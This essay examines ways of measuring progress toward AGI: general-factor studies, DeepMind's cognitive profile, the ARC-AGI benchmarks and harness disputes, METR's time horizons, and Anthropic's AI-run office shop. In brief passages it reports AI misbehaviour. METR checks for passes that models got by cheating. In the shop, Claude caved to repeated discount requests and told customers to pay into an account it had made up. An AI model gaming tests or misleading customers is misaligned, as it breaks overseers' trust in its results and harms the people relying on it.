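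Part of that 90% reflects progress, since later models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. Krakauer also compared models from the same period. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. This is the "rise and fall" in the title. Krakauer attributes it to companies all following the same approach at first, with larger networks and more data, then beginning to specialise in areas such as programming and step-by-step reasoning.

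Each period has just seven models, so the fall is only suggestive. Saturation may also explain part of it, because scores that are all near the maximum hardly vary, which can weaken correlations. Krakauer had complete data for only four models released after September 2024, too few to test whether a second general factor had appeared.

After subtracting the general factor from the scores, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations between the benchmarks and concluded that models trade some skills off against others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, what remains of each model's five scores adds up to about zero, so when one remainder is high, others must be low. If the remainders also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25. Krakauer found −0.24, so the average isn't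 evidence of a trade-off.

In the benchmark results, competition mathematics grouped with advanced science, while school mathematics grouped with programming. *A Definition of AGI* treats school and competition mathematics as parts of one ability, as human test theory does. This suggests that machines' abilities may divide differently from people's, though 19 models are too few to establish it.

A strong general factor would not make a model an AGI by the ten-ability definition. The factor describes how models differ from one another, so a test on which every model scores zero contributes nothing to it. The main analysis also included no tests of lasting memory, hearing or vision. Models can therefore have a stronger general factor than people while all lacking an ability that almost every person has. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this and gave on-the-spot reasoning no extra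 weight because, although it predicts people's other abilities well, it may not predict an AI's.

### DeepMind's cognitive profile

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoids some of these problems by giving no total score. It too lists ten abilities, but different ones. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

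Testers would give a system many tasks for each ability, keeping the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each ability. A system below the median on even one ability would probably struggle with some ordinary tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

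The human sample is the main improvement on the ten-part score, because it replaces a hypothetical well-educated adult with the results of real people. It is also a lower standard than mastery of every test. But including tools makes some results hard to interpret. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures the system's memory. Banning tools has drawbacks too, and Krakauer compares a ban to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down.

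A profile still averages the tasks within each ability. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, note that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They recommend also showing how each system's success changes with difficulty. This would matter for current chatbots, which can solve research problems in mathematics and still miscount the objects in a picture.

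Google DeepMind's researchers illustrated the framework only with hypothetical systems, because many of the tests did not exist yet. They found that tests were most lacking for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. The company launched a public competition to create new ones.

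## ARC-AGI and learning an unfamiliar task

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that test how well people and machines learn a task they have never seen. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and he and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, which now runs the series. By November 2026, the strongest models scored above 90% on all three versions, but ARC Prize still doesn't consider those models AGI.

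### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough training data can produce almost any level of skill. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat someone who has played a few hundred, but the person learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two students learn Spanish equally well, one in a month and the other in a year, the faster one seems to be the better learner, unless that student already spoke Italian.

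Chollet designed his puzzles to control for prior knowledge and practice. They require only "core knowledge", which children usually have by the age of four, such as how to count a few objects or tell the inside of a shape from the outside. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so practising on other puzzles should help very little.

A puzzle consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce its partner. A simple invented puzzle might go like this:

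1. In the first pair, the input grid has a grey square outline on a black background. In the output, the inside of the square is yellow. The rule might be to fill every grey outline with yellow.
2. In the second pair, the input has two outlines, one with a gap in its side. Only the complete one is yellow in the output, so the rule must apply only to closed outlines.
3. In the third pair, the input has a closed outline shaped like an L, and it too is yellow inside in the output. The rule therefore isn't limited to squares.
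4. The new grid has five outlines of various shapes, two of them with gaps. The solver should fill the other three and leave everything else alone.

Every cell has to be right, and the solver gets two attempts. A language model usually receives the grids as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour.

### The first two versions

Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version of the test, reports that the winning program in a 2020 contest solved only about 20%, by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models trained only to predict text also did badly, and making them larger hardly helped. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5% with systems that continued training on each puzzle's own examples. OpenAI's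 o1 and o3, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, then made the first big gains by general-purpose models. Several models now score 98.5%.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two of them solved. The table shows how quickly scores rose. The contest entries had to run offline on limited hardware.

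| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | 91% |

The December 2025 scores come from ARC Prize (2025), and the later model scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Yi-Chia Chen won the latest contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the contest's Grand Prize.

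One reason not to take these scores as direct measures of general intelligence is that very narrow systems can do fairly well. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It is almost 60,000 times smaller than LLaMa-3.1-405B and cannot hold a conversation.

Companies may also have produced some of the skill by training models on more data for the task, as Chollet had warned in 2019. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. A company could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its answers automatically and train on the reasoning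 that worked. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether companies had trained on such data deliberately, or how much it had raised the scores.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. In one public game, the player has to work out how to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the corner of the screen.

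Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, which later levels combine with new ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also made the private games differ from the public ones, so that training on copies of the public games would help less than similar training had with earlier versions of the benchmark.

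ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public to test candidate games in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game. It accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played. This is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person can't solve them all, and OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

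The scoring measures how efficiently a player learns, by counting moves. For each level, let *h* be roughly the median number of moves among the testers who finished it, and let *a* be the number of moves the AI took. The AI's score for the level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap of 115%. If the human baseline is 20 moves and a model takes 25, it scores (20/25)², or 64%. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline earns only 25%, and failing the level earns nothing. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

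Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts once, the second twice, and so on up to five times for the last. The table shows an invented example.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
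| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.03. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 27%, even though the model finished four of the five levels. A model can therefore get a low score by solving most levels slowly or by solving hardly any.

At launch, however, the models had problems besides slowness. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, at 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. In May, their successors still scored below 0.5%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their games to find out why. The models noticed the effects of their actions but could not use them to work out accurately how the game worked. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves how to turn the container and dip it, but never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, an old arcade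 game, and wasted moves on that assumption. In another game, Opus finished the first level with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then failed the second because it kept relying on that idea.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so good at other things. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's memory features.

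With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The baseline leaves out testers who failed a level, so Astra was more efficient than the median successful player. Once the strongest models figure out how a game works, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had predicted that AI would still need many more moves than people even after it could finish the games.

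Astra also invented a notation to keep track of the games. In one, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning it should lengthen the piece with colour number 8 and then shorten the one with colour number 10. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. Astra built its own tools when another harness let it run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle fights and predict patrols, and then compared its predictions with what happened, which is close to the opposite of what the models did in May.

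Astra cost much more to run than the human testers cost to pay. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Testers received about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they finished, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a successful tester. ARC Prize deliberately measured efficiency only by the number of moves, to make people and machines comparable. But a measure that included money or electricity would put people well ahead.

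The move count also leaves out any practice Astra had in training, which Chollet's definition takes into account but outsiders cannot see. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, its few moves would be weaker evidence of efficient learning. The differences between the private and public games reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### Whether the higher score belongs to the model

OpenAI first objected to ARC Prize's methods over the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings so that the testing software kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them. ARC Prize's software at the time kept only the latest 175,000 characters of the conversation. Each view of the game takes up at least 4,096 characters, one for each cell, so the model could see at most about 42 views at once. OpenAI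 found that Sol could read its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again each time.

The adapter uses the same two settings for Astra, while the standard harness keeps only the notes in Astra's visible replies. The table shows ARC Prize's results for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
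| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, far more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The Next Web concluded that the software mattered more than the reasoning. Oddly, in the standard harness, no reasoning did better than low reasoning. This may be because a model that can't reason privately reasons more in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. If so, much of the difference between the two harnesses comes from how much the model remembers.

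There is a good case for crediting the model with the higher score. The adapter gives Astra access to its own earlier work, but no rules, strategies or tools for the games. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment before, and a test that took away this memory would not measure how well they learn. The settings also don't guarantee a high score. With the same two settings, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones Astra played.

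The case against is that some software can make almost any strong model look good at these games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a score of 99% on the public games using two older Claude models. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness that raised Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to finishing every level. If the harness accounts for much of these results, it may account for some of Astra's too. Choosing what to write down is also part of learning, and the standard harness tests every company's models on it under the same conditions. Those conditions may not have been fully equal for GPT-5.6 Sol, since The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested it through an outdated interface.

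But these harnesses differ in what they give the model. Zeng and colleagues had their models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan, so people supplied a method for solving the games. Such methods may not work on other games. ARC Prize found that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's adapter supplies memory but no method for solving the games. In March, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would eventually become part of companies' models.

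On balance, the 99.9% is a fair score for Astra with a working memory, and it better indicates what a chatbot can do because ChatGPT uses the same settings. The 62.7% is still useful for comparing companies and for showing how much Astra's score drops when it has to rely on its own notes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

### The results from November

Three models released in November scored above 97%. ARC Prize lists them without saying which harness each one used, but Faisal gives separate scores for some of them. The table also includes Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from October.

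| Model | Score in ARC Prize's list | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The listed scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those Faisal attributes to provider adapters. Fable's 97.7% must also come from something other than the standard harness, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1% probably does too. The listed scores are now too close to separate the leading models, so that version of the test is saturated. The standard harness still shows large differences, with Fable 5.2 well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

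Most cheaper models are still very bad at the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The harness may account for some of the difference, but these results suggest that being good at the grid puzzles does not make a model good at exploring an unfamiliar game. The near-perfect scores come from a few expensive models and do not represent chatbots in general.

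Purpose-built systems can do much better with a modest model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.6% on the games in ARC Prize's contest while running offline on a single graphics card. It used a freely available Chinese model and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. Frieder credits the result to many separate design and training choices. The score is higher than the 70.3% GPT-6.2 Astra got with the standard harness, but it is weaker evidence of general intelligence because Frieder prepared the system for this kind of game.

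### Moving goalposts

When OpenAI announced Astra as the start of an AGI era, ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are much simpler than the real world. In a game, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and the designer has set a fixed goal. Ordinary work often involves chance, other people and goals that nobody has stated clearly. A typical human attempt at a game also lasted only about seven minutes, so the test doesn't show whether a model could keep a new skill for weeks. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

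ARC Prize has responded to each success with a harder test, which can look like moving the goalposts. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that AGI had not arrived, since people could still create tasks that were easy for humans and hard for AI. They offered the upcoming games as the next example. Eight months later, Astra was beating the human baseline on those games. ARC Prize had also wrongly expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Anyone who thought in March that scores below 1% were good evidence against AGI should accept that scores near 100% are at least some evidence for it.

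However, ARC Prize did not invent its standard after AI systems did well on its benchmark. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each benchmark is one attempt to find such tasks, and the standard stays the same when an attempt fails. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), work on the second version started in late 2021, years before any system did well on the first. When ARC Prize released the games, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

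By Chollet's standard, a model isn't an AGI if there is a single ordinary task that people find easy and it can't do. Passing any one test only removes one possible counterexample. Turing, by contrast, took passing his test as evidence of thinking but didn't think failing it proved anything. Chollet's standard is reasonable, but it makes AGI much easier to rule out than to confirm, since nobody can try every possible task.

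How long models take to pass each version of the test may be more informative than whether they eventually pass it. The first version went unbeaten for about five years. A general-purpose model scored above 85% on the second within about 15 months, and on the third within six months. Each version was meant to be harder than the last, so the shrinking times suggest that short, self-contained puzzles that people can solve and the best models can't are becoming much harder to find.

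ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones, and ARC Prize is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. ARC Prize chose to test invention partly in response to AI's recent successes in mathematics, including proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, where people had already stated the problems precisely.

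It may be hard to test invention while keeping the tasks easy for ordinary people, as Chollet requires. Most people rarely have an important new idea, and they would probably do badly if asked for one in a 90-minute session. If ARC-AGI-4 is hard for them too, the standard for general intelligence really will have risen, because a model could fail the test and still be as capable as most people.

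## Time horizons and working without supervision

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours. Time horizons are better evidence than ARC-AGI-3 of whether a model can finish a long piece of work, because people need only a few minutes for a game in ARC-AGI-3. They are weaker evidence that a model can work unsupervised, because nearly all the tasks come with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check.

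### How METR measures a horizon

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 had about 230. Some take a person a second, and others more than 20 hours.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length.
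3. It runs the model as an agent on every task, usually six to eight times, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for passes that the model got by cheating.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.
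5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the slope.

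A model's 50% horizon describes its average success on tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

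A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The name also misleads people into thinking the model can work alone for that long, but a model that succeeds usually takes a fraction of the time. The 12 hours are for a person new to the job, like a freelancer who has never seen the code before. An employee who knows the project would often be faster. A model can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one.

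### From one hour to 27

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models then improved so fast that METR ran short of difficult tasks, a problem that Cotra, who works at METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the set took people longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time. METR later warned that the set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

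In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

An increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is about five doublings, or one every four months, so the two reports are roughly consistent with METR's estimate even though the tasks changed. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would pass a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, around September 2027. The original paper's trend put that in 2030.

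Nobody knows whether the pace will hold. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's earlier results. They match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Cotra's forecasts show how hard the pace is to predict, even for specialists. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March she raised that to more than 100. The 27-hour result is close to her first forecast, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better.

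Cotra also doubts that horizons of several weeks would mean much. Debugging one small error is a single task that people can't usefully share, while a month-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. She compares such projects to a school arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. If all long work were like that, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could handle a project of any size, with some copies of it dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that can be done without knowing the whole might take two months.

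### Why 80% is so much harder than 50%

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay from a Chinese business site, gives GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Those numbers are suspiciously close to METR's results for the much older Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours and a little over one hour), so Huxiu may have attached them to the wrong model. They are still realistic for a strong model of 2026 and are enough to work out the whole curve of success rate against task length.

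Twelve hours is 720 minutes. At 70 minutes the chance of success is 80%, so (70/720)^*β* must equal 1/4. That gives

*β* = ln 4 / ln(720/70) = 1.386 / 2.331 ≈ 0.59.

For a 24-hour task, *t*/*h* is 2 and 2^0.59 is about 1.5, so the estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. The table gives estimates for other task lengths.

| Skilled person's time | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
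| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The curve of success rate against task length is very shallow. Doubling the task from 12 to 24 hours lowers the model's success rate by only ten percentage points, but raising that rate from 50% to 80% requires tasks a tenth as long. This also helps explain news reports that seem to conflict. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A model with a horizon well below 40 hours could finish many such tasks and still fail at most of them.

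The higher threshold matters to an employer because somebody must find the failures and redo the work. Suppose that checking work takes a quarter as long as doing it, that the check catches every failure, and that a failed attempt is useless. With a model that succeeds half the time, people still spend 25% + 50% = 75% of the original hours. With one that succeeds 80% of the time, they spend 25% + 20% = 45%. If checking takes half as long as the job, the 50% model saves no time. Software often comes with automatic tests that make checking quick, which is one reason programmers can make good use of an unreliable model. A contract or a medical summary may take an expert nearly as long to check as to write.

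Some work needs a success rate far above 80%. In a January note on the limits of the method, one of the original paper's main authors at METR (2026) says that tasks where errors are costly and hard to detect may need at least 98% before they are worth automating. On the curve above, the model reaches 98% only on tasks that take a person about one minute. That figure is only illustrative, because METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure horizons at such high reliability. It would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

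Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. On a logistic curve, a capable model almost never fails at very short tasks, but real models occasionally do, and those few failures flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by recalculating the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

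METR found that other reasonable curves could make recent models' 50% horizons up to 35% shorter and their 80% horizons up to twice as long. Applying both extremes to the example gives horizons of about 7.8 hours and 140 minutes, so the longer is about three times the shorter instead of ten times. The estimated success rate on a 24-hour task drops to about 22%. The gap between 50% and 80% reliability is therefore real, but its reported size depends partly on the formula.

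### How well the numbers hold up

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although the time people take varies a lot. By its own estimate, only 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

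The doubling time stays the same even if METR misjudged the length of every task by the same factor. If every task were really twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double too. But if the factor grew with the length of the task, the doubling time would change. ErnestScribbler could not test one way this might happen, which is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their faster times would make the hard tasks look too short, and horizons would really be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

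Other errors partly offset each other. METR ignores people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. But some of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably only look long because of a slow tester or a bad guess. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours on the full set but just over seven hours without the few tasks that METR had made public. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the model was simply good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve.

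A different concern is that equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) does not assume that they are, and uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for a model. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By this analysis, some of the early growth in horizons overstated how much models had improved, but the more recent growth, from one hour upward, was harder to achieve.

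### Work that is hard to check

For its November update, METR also gave models work that calls for judgement. In one exercise, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, though that bar is evidently lower than producing a test METR would want to use.

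Training methods are a likely cause, because reinforcement learning depends on attempts that a computer can check. A researcher may not learn for months whether a new test of AI systems was a good idea, and philosophers may never agree on whether an argument works. Nobody can run millions of practice attempts on problems like these and reward the good ones. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, because the people measuring progress also have trouble deciding what counts as success.

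METR's time horizons may overstate how well models do ordinary work, because companies can train on the kind of task that METR can grade automatically. The original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Horizons also vary widely outside software. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for programming, and its January note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes.

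Companies have begun to publish results from their own employees' work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses these results to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. Extrapolating from that chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI found on its internal work and 177 times what Google found, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's models and about nine for Google's.

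Naam's figures are good evidence against that extrapolation but weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, which never showed an 80% horizon close to 26.7 hours. METR measured a little over one hour for Opus 4.6, about five or six times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of that gap could come from employees asking for things no one could have done, which would lower the success rate at every length. Even so, 12 minutes is very short for models that solve famous mathematical problems. An employee who gave one of them an hour's work should expect to check it.

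### Research speed at Anthropic

Another way to find out how much useful work models do is to study a company that relies on them, as METR did at Anthropic in October 2026 with access to internal evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

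Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that makes such important claims about its own progress.

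Some public evidence supports this. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Since coding is only part of research, research output must have grown by less. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could produce. The calculation rests on the doubtful assumption that AI-written code is as good per line as code from before 2025 and at least as concise. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

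If the estimate is about right, models are doing a lot of valuable work in one of the most demanding jobs. But that doesn't mean they can do the job alone. A company can double its speed by having researchers choose the questions and reject bad results while agents write the code. Under DeepMind's levels of autonomy, AI in that role is a collaborator rather than a fully autonomous agent.

### Shops run by AI

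Running a shop takes little technical skill, but nobody gives the shopkeeper a list of tasks, and it may take weeks to find out whether a decision was right. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and talked to customers over the office messaging system. People handled the physical work, such as restocking the fridge.

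By Anthropic's account, the model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and customers persuaded it to give repeated discounts. An employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount. It then announced a plan to end discounts, but went back to offering them within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

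The largest problem was judgement. The model tried to satisfy customers' requests, when a shopkeeper would have weighed them against the need to make a profit. Most of these failures were not failures of reasoning in the narrow sense, since a model that can write software can tell that $100 is more than $15. Memory may have played a part when the discounts came back, and the invented account was a factual error of a kind chatbots often make. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it agree too readily, and thought better instructions and business software would fix many of the mistakes.

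The length of the tasks wasn't the problem either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes, and a person could accept $100 for the drinks in a few seconds. A time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor predictor of how a model will handle other kinds of decisions, even much shorter ones.

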